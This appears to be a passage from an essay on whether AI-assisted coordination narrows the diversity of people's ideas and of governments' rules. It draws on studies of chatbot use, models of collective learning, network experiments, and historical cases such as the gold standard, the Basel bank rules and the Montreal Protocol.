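Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in real use by analysing WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over about a year. They extracted the ideas that users mentioned, arranged them in a tree of related topics, and selected the 2.5 per cent most concerned with morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of diversity ranges from 0, when all the ideas are the same, to 1, when they are all unrelated.

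If the loop were narrowing people's ideas, this measure should fall over time. It fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5, and both changes were statistically significant. When the researchers counted every idea in every message, the measure fell in both groups. But when they removed messages that looked automated, it rose again among GPT-3.5 users.

They also checked whether the trend changed direction suddenly when the website switched to a newer version of a model, since most other influences change gradually. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after all three switches. They then followed the most active 1 per cent of users individually, allowing for language, time and other differences. All six estimates of the new versions' effect pointed to less variety, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one was not (p = 0.07).

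These results are suggestive at best. A new model version may change what people ask about because it has different capabilities, regardless of its training data. WildChat also records only what people raised with a chatbot, and someone can ask fewer moral questions without changing their moral views. Qiu and colleagues write that they "aren't yet certain why there are such drops", and they propose randomised experiments, which AI companies could run most easily.

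### Convergence of values

In the Google DeepMind paper *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) present a mathematical model of a population in which everyone has a personal assistant that learns its user's values. Four things change a person's values: random exploration, the values of people nearby, the demands of local conditions, and the assistant, which pulls its user towards the values it has learned so far.

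The term normative mode collapse describes an outcome in which communities lose their distinct values and converge on an average that suits few of them. Suppose local conditions favour a value of +1 in one community and −1 in another. If the pull between the communities is as strong as the pull of local conditions, they settle at +1/3 and −1/3. If the pull between them is five times as strong as that of local conditions, they settle at +1/11 and −1/11, and little of the difference remains.

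The assistants do not cause this collapse, because once people's values stop changing, each assistant has learned them exactly and no longer pulls in any direction. But the assistants do slow people down. In the simplest version, in which one user adapts to steadily changing conditions, an assistant with the paper's default settings doubles how far the user lags behind.

If the developer instead builds its own values into every assistant, those values pull constantly on everybody, and communities become more alike even if they barely influence one another. This is closer to the situation of governments that all rely on a few suppliers. But this result follows from the model's equations, and the paper has no data on whether real assistants pull people's values in this way or how strongly. The model also assumes that changing conditions reveal which values are best. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge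 that some changes are harmful, such as the erosion of human rights, and that an assistant that holds people to their earlier values could then protect them.

### Ways to keep the advice varied

Buying from competing suppliers is the most obvious remedy, and Kim and colleagues tested it in a simulated job market. Each of 20 firms used an AI model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. When every firm used a different model, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview. That figure would have been 75 per cent if all the firms had used one model, because they would have interviewed the same people, and 0.3 per cent if they had ranked applicants at random. Some of the applicants who got no interview may have been unsuitable for the job, but the result suggests that competition removes much of the uniformity but still leaves a substantial amount.

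Using a wider variety of models can also make decisions less accurate. The simulated firms hired the best-rated people when they used the latest model from each of five companies, even though those models agreed with one another more than a random mix of models did. A government that chose a worse adviser for the sake of variety would get worse advice, while most of the benefit would go to everyone else.

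Users can also ask for variety. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five new wordings of their request for a metaphor on 12 topics and 15 models. In one, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and in another they told it to avoid whatever most models would write. With the best wordings, the most common idea made up about 35 per cent of the answers that could be classified, down from 48 per cent. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could be due to chance. The researchers did not check whether the answers were any good. A ministry could ask for ten defensible minimum sizes instead of one, but it would still need a reason to choose a different size from its neighbours.

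Changing how a model picks each word has worked less well. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, a method meant to make answers more varied, but 61 per cent of pairs still scored above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p is a poor test of the general approach, because human ratings collected by its inventors show no gain in variety. Jiang and colleagues would also like developers to train models for variety, so that users don't have to ask for it. They list several methods proposed by other researchers but did not test any.

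Personalised models are harder to judge. Qiu and colleagues argue that they would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. In their equations, though, λ₁λ₂ must exceed 1 in a loop between one person and one AI, compared with only 0.01 in a loop with 100 users. A personal assistant might well give its only user much more weight, so the risk to that person could remain. But people in separate loops would tend to make different mistakes, so a worldwide consensus would be less likely to form around any one mistake. None of these papers tested personalised models on people.

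Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether AI narrows the range of ideas people produce. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked people to write very short stories. Readers rated the stories as more creative when the writers had received AI ideas, but those stories were also more similar to one another. Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, found that AI increased variety. They showed more than 800 people ideas from earlier participants, from ChatGPT or from both, asked for new ones, and passed some of those on to the next participants. The groups that saw many AI ideas produced a wider range of ideas than the groups that saw only human ones, though the individual ideas were no more creative.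 People who see only one another's ideas can also become repetitive, and in that experiment the AI added new ideas.

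## What slower communication preserves

When talks on a shared fishing rule move slowly, fishers on each coast keep using their own methods for years, and one of those methods may turn out better than the rule that looks best today. How much the world loses by speeding up the talks depends on what people would have done with the extra time.

### Exploring and exploiting

A fisheries ministry can use the best minimum catch size it knows of (exploitation) or try another to see if it works better (exploration). March (1991) explains in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* why organisations tend to explore too little. The rewards of a new method are less certain than those of a known one, take longer to arrive, and often go to somebody else. People also get better at whatever they practise, so a mediocre method they have mastered can produce better results than a superior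 one they are still learning.

March modelled an organisation whose 50 members face 30 yes-or-no questions about the world. On each question, a member is equally likely to start with the right answer, the wrong answer or no answer. The organisation also has a set of official answers, which start blank.

1. Wherever the official answer differs from a member's own, the member adopts it with a fixed probability.
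2. The official answers move towards the majority view among members who currently know more than the organisation does.

In March's model, everyone eventually holds the same answers, and some of those answers are wrong. Nobody checks anything against the world, so the organisation can learn only from members who still disagree with it. Suppose it adopts a wrong answer to a question that 17 members had right. If members switch to the official answer with a probability of 0.9 per round, there is an 84 per cent chance that none of the 17 still disagrees after two rounds. If the probability is 0.1, about 14 still disagree, and the organisation has time to learn from them. In March's simulations, organisations ended up knowing most when they learned quickly from members who adopted the official answers slowly.

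A mixture of fast and slow members did better than a uniform group with the same average speed. But until everyone agreed, the fast members benefited from the slow ones, who gained nothing in return. March saw no obvious reason for anyone to volunteer to be slow.

The model probably exaggerates the value of holding out, because no new knowledge arrives after the start and an answer that everyone has dropped never comes back. Real biologists can gather new evidence by measuring the fish again.

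### Two treatments and some bad luck

People who can gather new evidence may still stop too early. The philosopher Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), describes four medical researchers who choose between an old treatment, whose success rate they all know, and a new one that may be better or worse. Each uses the treatment she thinks is better, sees her colleagues' results and updates her belief using Bayes' theorem. Using the old treatment gives them no evidence about the new one.

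Suppose the new treatment is better. Researchers C and D lean towards it, so they try it, and both get disappointing results. A disappointing result has a 60 per cent chance if the new treatment is worse and a 40 per cent chance if it is better, so each one multiplies the odds that it is better by two thirds.

| Researcher | Belief that the new treatment is better | After seeing both results | After seeing only her own |
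|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

If everyone sees both results, even D's confidence in the new treatment falls below 0.5. All four go back to the old treatment, so no new evidence arrives and they never return to the new one, even though it is better. This has a 16 per cent chance of happening in the first round. If D had seen only her own result, she would have tried the new treatment again. She might still have given up later, because if she carried on alone with the same odds of a good or bad result each time, she would have only a one in three chance of never giving up.

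Unlike people in an information cascade, the researchers in Zollman's model see all the evidence behind one another's choices. They go wrong because their beliefs determine which evidence they collect next.

Simulations of larger groups show the same pattern. A group of ten researchers settles on the better treatment about 89 per cent of the time if everyone sees every result, and about 97 per cent if they sit in a ring and see only their two neighbours' results. When Zollman added to the ring one person whose results everybody could see, the group's reliability was between the two. The fully connected groups settled much faster, and across all the possible networks of six people, the more reliable ones generally took longer.

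Transient diversity helps the group in this model. It is a period in which different people keep trying different approaches long enough to identify the best one, but it has to end. In a 2010 paper, Zollman combined sparse communication with researchers who held extreme initial beliefs, and the group stayed divided instead of settling on the truth.

A worldwide treaty would limit experimentation more than full communication does. The researchers in Zollman's model still decide for themselves after seeing all the results, so one who is hopeful enough about the new treatment can keep testing it. Governments bound to a single minimum size have to stop testing other sizes, whatever they believe. AI that helped governments share evidence quickly while they kept separate rules would therefore be less dangerous than AI that helped them quickly adopt the same rule.

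### A narrow range of hard problems

Zollman's simulations used a very hard problem. The old treatment worked 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent, and each researcher treated 1,000 patients per round. With a difference this small, the better treatment looks worse in nearly half of all batches of 1,000 patients. If the new treatment worked 53 per cent of the time, it would look worse in only about 3 per cent of batches.

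*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) reran the model with easier problems. With six researchers, the ring's advantage fell to about 2 percentage points when the new treatment worked 51 per cent of the time, and it disappeared at 53 per cent. Larger groups and larger batches of patients also reduced the advantage. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, fully connected groups found the better treatment 99.12 per cent of the time and took 20 rounds on average. Rings always found it but took 1,977 rounds. If a round lasted a month, the ring would take about 165 years to improve reliability by less than one percentage point.

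Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that cutting communication is poor advice even for hard problems, since a community can do better by collecting more data or by having some people test the option they think is worse. They still accept that transient diversity helps, because that result holds across many models.

But people may not want to do the testing. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman 2025) treats exploration as a kind of public good, because one person takes the risk of trying something that may be inferior and the whole group benefits. *Experimentation in Networks* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn 2022) analyses how people act when they know this. The more neighbours they can learn from, the less they experiment, so the group produces less information as it becomes better connected. People are still best off with a moderate number of connections, because with too few they miss many of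 each other's discoveries.

Another reason to discount Zollman's result is that sparse communication helped most when the two treatments were almost equally good, so choosing the worse one would do little harm. The result matters more for rules whose harm is serious but rarely visible. For example, a fishing rule that raised the yearly chance of a stock collapsing from 1 per cent to 2 per cent would eventually be disastrous, yet most coasts would see no sign of it for decades.

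### Experiments that disagree

The experiments with people began as tests of a 2007 simulation by David Lazer and Allan Friedman. The simulated problem-solvers copied a more successful contact if they had one and otherwise tried small changes of their own. Their task was like looking for the highest of many hills in fog, where someone who only walks uphill can end up on a lower one. Well-connected groups improved faster at first, but poorly connected groups did better in the long run because their members had not all converged on the same solution.

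Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, found instead that groups scored higher when news travelled through them faster. They ran 256 online games in which groups of 16 people searched a hidden map for the highest-scoring point over 15 rounds. Each player saw the choices and scores of three others, and the researchers varied how many steps news needed to cross the group. The faster networks did better even on a map with features that were supposed to favour slow ones.

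That advantage is less certain than it sounds. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) reanalysed 232 of the games. The effect was clear across individual games (p = 0.01) but not when they compared only the averages of the eight networks (p = 0.08). Every player had three contacts, so the experiment also provides little evidence about what happens when everybody sees everything.

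Derex and Boyd (2016) did test that in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, they had 144 students work in groups of six to develop a remedy for an imaginary virus, with 72 attempts each. Good combinations of ingredients unlocked new ingredients along two separate paths, and the best remedies required advanced ingredients from both. In some groups, everyone saw everyone else's remedies, while in others, students worked in pairs and occasionally switched pairs.

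None of the fully connected groups got far enough along both paths, compared with 58.3 per cent of the partly connected groups. The fully connected groups were ahead early on, but they made their best remedy after an average of only 35 attempts. Separation did not always produce variety, and three of the five partly connected groups that failed did so because all their pairs had happened to follow the same path.

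In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) varied when people communicated. Groups of three looked for the shortest route through 25 cities on a map and had 17 rounds to improve their answers.

| Could see the others' routes | Found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group |
|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 |
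| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 |

The difference between intermittent contact and no contact could be due to chance. But the average route was as good with intermittent contact as with constant contact, and worse with no contact, so people who met every third round got most of the benefits of both constant contact and no contact. Even the person with the best route in a group improved most in the rounds when contact resumed, apparently by borrowing good sections from routes that were worse overall.

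In a second set of trials, people could reload their own best route with one click. They explored less, and all three arrangements found the shortest route 38 to 39 per cent of the time. An AI adviser that always has the best-known answer ready might have a similar effect, though the experiment did not test one.

### What explains the differences

Derex and Boyd attribute their disagreement with Mason and Watts to the difference between the tasks. On the map, a player could jump to any point at any time, so one lucky guess could get a group off a minor hill. In the search for a remedy, each discovery depended on earlier ones, and a group far along one path had to accept much worse remedies for a while to start on the other. Building institutions is more like the search for a remedy, because ports, quotas and courts all build on earlier choices.

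Which network works best also depends on how people learn from their contacts. *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) simulated people with different skills who could either copy a contact's solution or ask what the contact would try next in their position. A sparse network worked better when they mostly copied, and a fully connected one worked better when they mostly asked for suggestions. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) reproduced both Lazer and Friedman's result and the opposite one by changing how people learned from one another.

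The way a study measures success can also favour fast or slow communication. Mason and Watts's game added up scores from every round, which rewards groups that find something good quickly, while Derex and Boyd looked for late discoveries, which rewards patience. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, which measured both the best solution and the average, reports that slow networks won every trial in its data science competitions.

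AI agents may need protection from early agreement more than people do. He and colleagues had groups of 16 copies of an OpenAI open-weight model play a version of the map game. In the first round, 7,677 of 7,680 choices were the exact centre of the map. The agents later chose a point close to a contact's previous choice 77 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for people. By the last round, the agents were typically 2 or 3 squares apart, while people were still about 10 apart.

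Adding one sentence that told the agents to choose their first point at random raised their average score by 9.4 points out of 100, more than three times the difference between the best and worst networks. The agents then copied even more often, 86 per cent of the time, so the varied start must have mattered more than the later imitation. This was only one model with one set of instructions, but adding a sentence is a far easier way to get variety than ten years of slow diplomacy.

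### Europe's rival states

The best-known historical argument for disunity comes from early modern Europe. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), the economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that between 1500 and 1700 Europe combined political division with a shared intellectual life. Scholars wrote to one another across borders, often in Latin, and printers sold their books abroad. Rulers and churches tried to silence many of these scholars but could not coordinate well enough to succeed. Thomas Hobbes fled from England to Paris in 1640, then returned to London after *Leviathan* offended people in Paris as well.

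In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that Europe eventually became rich because nobody managed to rebuild the Roman Empire. At its height, Rome ruled roughly four fifths of Europe's population, and no later power held a comparable share for long. China, by contrast, reunited repeatedly. Scheidel thinks competition between European states, and between groups within them, gave inventors, merchants and dissenters room that a single empire would have denied them.

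Columbus is the usual example. Portugal turned him down, and Spain later paid for his voyage. Portugal's experts were right that he had badly underestimated the distance to Asia, but because Europe's states made their own decisions, he could still get funding elsewhere. His voyage led to the European discovery of the Americas, which was a catastrophe for the people who already lived there.

Europe's disunity also did great harm. By the sociologist Charles Tilly's count, Europe's great powers were at war with one another in about 95 per cent of the years of the sixteenth century and 94 per cent of the seventeenth. The Thirty Years' War killed millions. Each state maintained its own army and customs posts, and merchants on the Rhine had to stop repeatedly to pay tolls. With nuclear weapons, the same rivalry could do far more harm today.

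Critics doubt that division explains Europe's success. Philip Hoffman points out that India's rival states fought almost constantly in the eighteenth century without overtaking Europeans in military technology. China developed printing and gunpowder under the Tang dynasty, which ruled a largely unified empire. Kenneth Pomeranz argues that the richest parts of China kept up with the richest parts of Europe until the late eighteenth century, and that Britain then pulled ahead because it had conveniently located coal and access to the resources of the Americas. Scheidel can reply that division was necessary but not sufficient, though this is hard to test because the industrial revolution began only once.

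If Mokyr is right, Europe resembled the partly connected groups in the experiments, because ideas crossed its borders easily but governments' orders did not. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) also supports an intermediate degree of fragmentation. Mokyr's argument favours AI translation, which would help ideas travel. But AI that helped governments enforce common rules could remove the refuge that Hobbes relied on.

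### Hanson on cultural drift

In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024) and related essays, Hanson argues that the world is losing something more basic than a supply of new ideas, namely the selection among cultures that used to correct their mistakes. A few centuries ago the world had a vast number of small peasant cultures, most of them poor. A culture that adopted harmful norms tended to starve, lose wars or copy a more successful neighbour. These cultures have since merged into nations, which he believes are now merging into a single world culture. With fewer cultures, and with wealth and peace to protect them, a culture can keep harmful norms for much longer before it suffers for them. Norms also change faster than they used to, so he expects culture to drift away from the norms that would sustain it.

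He is concerned with values that a whole culture shares, such as what gives people status or how many children they ought to have. His concern doesn't extend to business methods and technology, which keep improving because companies still compete. His main evidence is fertility, which is now below the level needed to replace the population in more than half of the world's countries.

One objection is that selection among cultures has always corrected mistakes slowly. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used records of how often groups in New Guinea died out to estimate how fast such selection could work. They concluded that a single beneficial practice would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. Deliberate learning can change a law within a few years, so the world may have replaced a slow way of correcting mistakes with a faster one.

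Selection also favors cultures that spread, whether or not they are good to live in. Slavery survived for thousands of years in a world with many competing cultures, and conquest often helped it spread. Someone who worries about moral errors has little reason to trust cultural selection.

The world may not be merging in the way Hanson describes, either. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev found in surveys from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 that values had grown further apart, especially on tolerance and self-expression. Hanson could reply that behavior matters more than survey answers. Fertility has fallen below replacement in Brazil, Iran and South Korea, whose stated values differ a great deal. But contraception, schooling and lower child mortality spread to all three countries, and these could have lowered fertility without a shared culture.

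### When friction is worth having

People learn nothing from a delay if the same old fishing rule applies on every coast during negotiations. Delay also achieves little when the evidence is already clear. By the late 1980s, scientists had strong evidence of what was damaging the ozone layer, and a slower treaty would mostly have allowed more damage.

Slower communication is more useful when the parties are actually trying different things, when a bad rule could easily look good for years, and when people would stop gathering evidence about an alternative once they dropped it. It is especially useful if later improvements build on earlier choices, as they did in the search for a remedy. Even then, people eventually need to hear about one another's results.

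The difficulty of coordination is also a poor safeguard because it does not slow everyone equally. A large fishing company can pay lawyers to negotiate in twenty countries at once, while the villages that fish the same waters may struggle to hold a single meeting. The World Trade Organization runs a "Geneva Week" for governments that have no permanent office in Geneva, which rich countries don't need. When coordination is difficult, powerful groups can still manage it, and most of the proposals that are never considered come from weaker groups, which reduces the variety that friction is supposed to protect.

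Poor communities may also bear the losses from which everyone else learns. A village that can't afford to join an agreement is much like the slow members in March's model. It goes on fishing under its old rule, the signatories learn from the comparison, and if the old rule is worse, the village is worse off. If countries want some coasts to fish under different rules, they could ask for volunteers and pay them, and could also choose rules worth testing.

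## How errors in shared rules come to light, and whether AI speeds this up

When coasts keep different fishing rules, people can compare the results. Suppose that over ten years catches fall by 30 per cent on coasts that set a minimum size for caught fish and by 10 per cent on coasts that don't. If the water has warmed equally everywhere, warming probably explains 10 points of the larger fall and the rule explains the other 20. If every coast had adopted the rule, people would see only the 30 per cent fall and could blame all of it on warming.

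### How people find errors

If countries adopt a rule one after another over ten years, researchers can compare early adopters with late ones, even though every country ends up with the same rule. If AI helps all of them adopt it in the same month, researchers can't make that comparison.

People can also find errors by waiting, by arguing and by listening to complaints. Waiting reveals sudden disasters more reliably than slow declines, which usually have several possible causes. Argument can expose an error before anybody adopts the rule, but people argue against good rules too. Animals and people not yet born cannot complain, and complaints from other victims help only if those victims know what is harming them and somebody listens. In the 1950s, people in the Japanese fishing town of Minamata fell ill after eating fish contaminated with mercury from a chemical factory. Doctors reported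 the disease in 1956 and fishermen protested at the factory in 1959, but the government did not officially blame the factory until 1968.

### Leaving the gold standard

Under the gold standard, governments promised to exchange their money for a fixed amount of gold, which fixed the exchange rates between their currencies. Most large economies returned to it in the 1920s. When the Depression came, the promise limited how far they could create money or cut interest rates, because they might run out of gold. Britain left the gold standard in September 1931, and the Scandinavian countries soon followed. The United States devalued in 1933 and Belgium in 1935, while France stayed on gold until the autumn of 1936.

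*Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s* (Eichengreen and Sachs, 1984) compares ten European countries. By 1935 Britain's currency had lost 41 per cent of its value in gold, while France's had lost nothing. On the line of best fit for the ten countries, industrial production in 1935 was about 113 per cent of its 1929 level for a country that devalued as much as Britain, and about 85 per cent for one that did not devalue. Countries that devalued also tended to export more, and their real wages and interest rates were lower.

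Ten countries are a small sample, and the correlation could mean that recovery made devaluation easier. Eichengreen and Sachs think this unlikely, because in annual data every devaluation came before the recovery. When countries devalued also depended heavily on memories of the 1920s. France had been through repeated currency crises between 1922 and 1926, so its public and politicians would not consider another devaluation. Britain had no such memories, and once it had left gold, hardly anyone there proposed going back.

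The comparison has another weakness, which would affect many trials of rival rules. Britain's devaluation made French goods relatively expensive, and the countries that devalued drew in gold from elsewhere, so part of the gap between Britain and France was harm that Britain had caused. Eichengreen and Sachs still conclude that all countries would have gained if they had devalued together and created more money. But in their model, equal devaluations with no extra money change nothing. The comparison could show that gold was holding countries back, but economists needed a theory to work out what would happen if every country left it.

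This error came to light because countries followed different policies, though nobody had planned it that way. A financial crisis forced Britain off gold. John Maynard Keynes had attacked Britain's return to gold in 1925, but the government went ahead. Even when the evidence was visible, France watched Britain recover for several years before leaving gold too. Economists took longer still. In a 1984 paper, Eichengreen and Sachs reported that almost everyone who wrote about the devaluations still dismissed or condemned them, although much of the data in the paper's graphs came from League of Nations volumes published in the 1930s.

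### The Basel rules for banks

In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and bank supervisors, set a common minimum for the capital of internationally active banks. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before they reach depositors and other lenders. Banks had to hold more capital against assets the committee considered riskier. *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation* (2019), by the law professor Roberta Romano, gives the amounts required before the 2008 financial crisis.

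| $1,000 held in | Capital required | Loss that would use up this capital |
|---|---|---|
| A business loan | $80 | 8% |
| A home mortgage | $40 | 4% |
| Highly rated mortgage securities | $16 | 1.6% |
| US government bonds | $0 | Any loss |

The $40 of capital that a bank needed for a $1,000 mortgage could therefore support $2,500 of mortgage securities. Favouring mortgages was partly political, but it also made sense in the 1980s, when most borrowers had good credit and owed much less than their homes were worth. By the mid-2000s, lenders were giving subprime mortgages to people with poor credit, who could repay only if house prices kept rising. Rating agencies gave securities based on these loans the same high grades as before, so the capital requirement did not rise with the risk.

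Romano argues that harmonising bank rules under Basel turned what could have been a largely American problem into a global one, because it gave banks everywhere the same reason to buy the same assets. In January 2007, vehicles set up by commercial banks owed $714 billion in dollar-denominated debt in one of the short-term markets that later collapsed. Vehicles sponsored by non-US banks owed $412 billion of it. She adds that insurers, pension funds and hedge funds, which the Basel rules did not cover, held fewer mortgage securities on average than banks did.

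Evidence from American banks counts against part of her explanation. They all faced similar rules, yet Erel, Nadauld and Stulz (2014), in *Why Did Holdings of Highly Rated Securitization Tranches Differ So Much*, found that a typical bank held trivial amounts of highly rated securities, while some large banks held amounts exceeding their core capital. The big holders tended to be banks that created such securities. An earlier version, *Why Did U.S. Banks Invest in Highly-Rated Securitization Tranches?* (2011), suggests that these banks kept some to convince investors of the quality. American regulators had also adopted the low requirement for rated securities in a separate rule. The Basel rules probably made the mistake more attractive to banks in many countries, but some banks might well have made it without them.

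The usual defence of common rules is that without them countries would weaken their standards to attract banks. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the committee, calls this a "race to the bottom". It also notes that banks' claims on foreigners exceeded $37 trillion in mid-2025. A bank that fails under one country's lax rules can harm people in many others.

The rules are also only minimums, and BIS's *Quality, simplicity and transparency* says many countries set stricter ones. Canada, for example, capped the total size of a bank relative to its capital, however safe its assets were supposed to be. No Canadian bank failed in the crisis, though cautious mortgage lending also helped. The committee later added a similar cap to its worldwide rules, so it did learn from national differences. But a minimum only lets countries try stricter rules, so they can't test whether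 looser ones would work as well.

The error came to light in 2007, at enormous cost, when house prices fell and lenders panicked. The rule had been in place for 19 years. Again, critics had spoken up before the failure. In 2001, a group of economists including Charles Goodhart warned the committee that its next set of rules relied too much on rating agencies and could make crises worse by leading banks to act alike.

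Once the crisis revealed the problem, the committee moved fairly quickly. It announced higher minimums in September 2010 and agreed the design of the new rules, Basel III, later that year, according to BIS's *Basel III and global cooperation*. The Basel Committee (2022) found that the reforms had made banks more resilient, though it was evaluating its own reforms. Romano points out that the revised rules still favour mortgages over business loans. Goodhart and Wagner (2012), in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, criticised the rules for ignoring how similar the biggest banks had become.

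Romano would let a country depart from the rules if other members approved its plan and monitored the results. She accepts that banks often copy one another without encouragement from regulators, and that diversity would not prevent every crisis. Her proposal would also have to overcome the pressure to conform. *Mind the gap* (Beck, Jones and Knaack, 2019) explains that poorer countries adopt standards written mainly by rich ones even when those standards suit them badly, partly because regulators worry about their reputation.

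### The ozone treaty and its substitutes

Nobody could have tested the Montreal Protocol by comparing places, because all countries share one atmosphere. If half the world had kept using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the ozone layer would have been damaged for everyone. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland found the original problem by reasoning in 1974, when they predicted that CFCs would destroy ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica that no model had predicted. The treaty, which governments signed in 1987, has been a great success. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026) estimates that it will also avoid about 2.5°C of warming by 2100. IGSD is an advocacy group, but the climate benefit is not in doubt, because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases.

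Manufacturers replaced CFCs with other chemicals and eventually with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but trap heat. Over a century, a kilogram of the HFC most used in cooling causes 1,470 times as much warming as a kilogram of carbon dioxide, according to NOAA's *How has the protection of climate by the Montreal Protocol expanded*.

The switch was still an improvement. Emissions of ozone-destroying chemicals peaked in 1987, when their warming effect equalled that of roughly 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, while HFC emissions in 2020 were equivalent to about 1 billion. But HFC emissions were growing as more people bought refrigerators and air conditioners. Without new limits, they could have reached 5 billion tonnes by 2050 and nearly 10 billion by 2100, which would have cancelled the improvement.

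In 2016 the parties agreed to the Kigali Amendment, which cuts production and use of the most harmful HFCs by more than 80 per cent over 30 years. NOAA projects that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of global warming by 2100, with HFCs still adding about 0.06°C.

Chemists could discover this flaw before the climate warmed, because they can measure in a laboratory how much heat a gas absorbs. The first report of the UN's climate panel listed the warming effect of HFCs in 1990. Finding the error therefore took almost no time, but correcting it took 26 years. Two island states, Micronesia and Mauritius, formally proposed HFC limits under the treaty in 2009, and the negotiations took seven more years. Laboratory measurements, rather than good procedure, exposed the error, but the treaty's regular scientific reviews kept the parties aware of it, and they could extend a system of limits and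 funding that already worked.

Some of the newest substitutes may also have a flaw. A refrigerant now common in car air conditioning lasts only 12 days in the air and causes very little warming. But Umweltbundesamt's *German agencies classify TFA as toxic substance* explains that it can break down almost completely into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), a chemical that hardly degrades. Some pesticides also produce TFA. ISPRA's *RAC-77* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an expert committee of the European Chemicals Agency unanimously recommended classifying TFA as toxic to reproduction. NOAA's 2022 account says that levels in rain and seawater are generally far below toxic limits, so the problem may be small. But TFA accumulates, and if those limits turn out to be wrong, nobody will be able to remove it from the sea.

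### What AI can find by reading and reasoning

Keynes, the economists of 2001 and the chemists of 1990 saw the errors years before governments did. They are easy to identify in hindsight, but at the time they competed for attention with critics who were wrong. AI that produces many more objections to every draft treaty will help only if a reasonable share of those objections are right.

AI is getting much better at finding errors in scientific papers. In May 2025, Guijin Son and colleagues tested models on 83 published papers with errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model found 21 per cent of the errors, and only 6 per cent of its warnings, about one in 16, matched a known error. In December 2025, Federico Bianchi and colleagues used a checker built on GPT-5 to look for mistakes in AI papers, and human experts confirmed 263 (83 per cent) of the 316 possible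 mistakes they reviewed. The later test was easier because it counted any clear mistake, and most were minor. Newer models would probably do better on both tests.

The Basel rules contained a flaw that a careful reader could have found with arithmetic. Governments could look for such flaws by telling AI agents to make as much money as possible under a draft rule and watching what they do. Given the 1988 rules and a later option to use credit ratings, the agents would soon have found that $40 of capital could support $2,500 of securities. They would only need to look for the same profits as real bankers, not imitate them closely. But they could not have learned from the text of the rules whether house prices would fall.

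For questions like that, governments need forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores people and AI models on the probabilities they give for future events. The score is the average squared gap between the probability and what happened, so lower is better, and someone who always said 50 per cent would score 0.25. In October 2025, superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.081 and the best AI model scored 0.101. Based on the trend at that time, the institute expected AI to catch up around November 2026.

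A good record on short-term questions is weaker evidence that AI can predict slow effects. Nobody can score a 20-year forecast until the 20 years have passed, and a model that predicts next month's inflation well may be poor at predicting how fishing changes the evolution of fish. Testing AI on old questions is difficult because the outcomes are usually in its training data. Companies may not do much to improve forecasts of slow effects either. 80,000 Hours expects them to build forecasting tools for profitable uses such as financial trading, with much less pressure to predict other things.

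### Simulated people

Many rules fail because people respond to them in unexpected ways, so governments would like to try a policy on simulated people first. Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 simulate the responses of representative samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments, which had measured 476 effects on more than 100,000 real people. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, and the correlation was just as high for unpublished studies that the model could not have read, but GPT-4 tended to exaggerate the size of the effects.

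Survey experiments mostly measure what people say after reading something. Yaoyu Chen, Yuheng Hu and Yingda Lu (2025) tried to predict what people do, using about 300 field experiments from economics journals. Their system predicted 78 per cent of the results correctly, but was less accurate on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Since these experiments had been published, the model's training data may have included reports of some of them.

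Simulations of particular individuals have done much worse. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues gave AI models extensive information about real Americans and compared the answers of these "digital twins" with the people's own answers in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation was only about 0.2, so the twins accounted for roughly 4 per cent of the differences between people. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's did. Adding detailed personal information did little to improve predictions of the average answer.

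The twins were more accurate for people who were better educated, richer and politically moderate. If the same is true of policy simulations, a government testing a fishing rule would learn least about poor villages, which may have the most to lose and the fewest ways to complain. If the simulated villagers run on the same model as the AI that drafted the rule, they might also share its mistakes.

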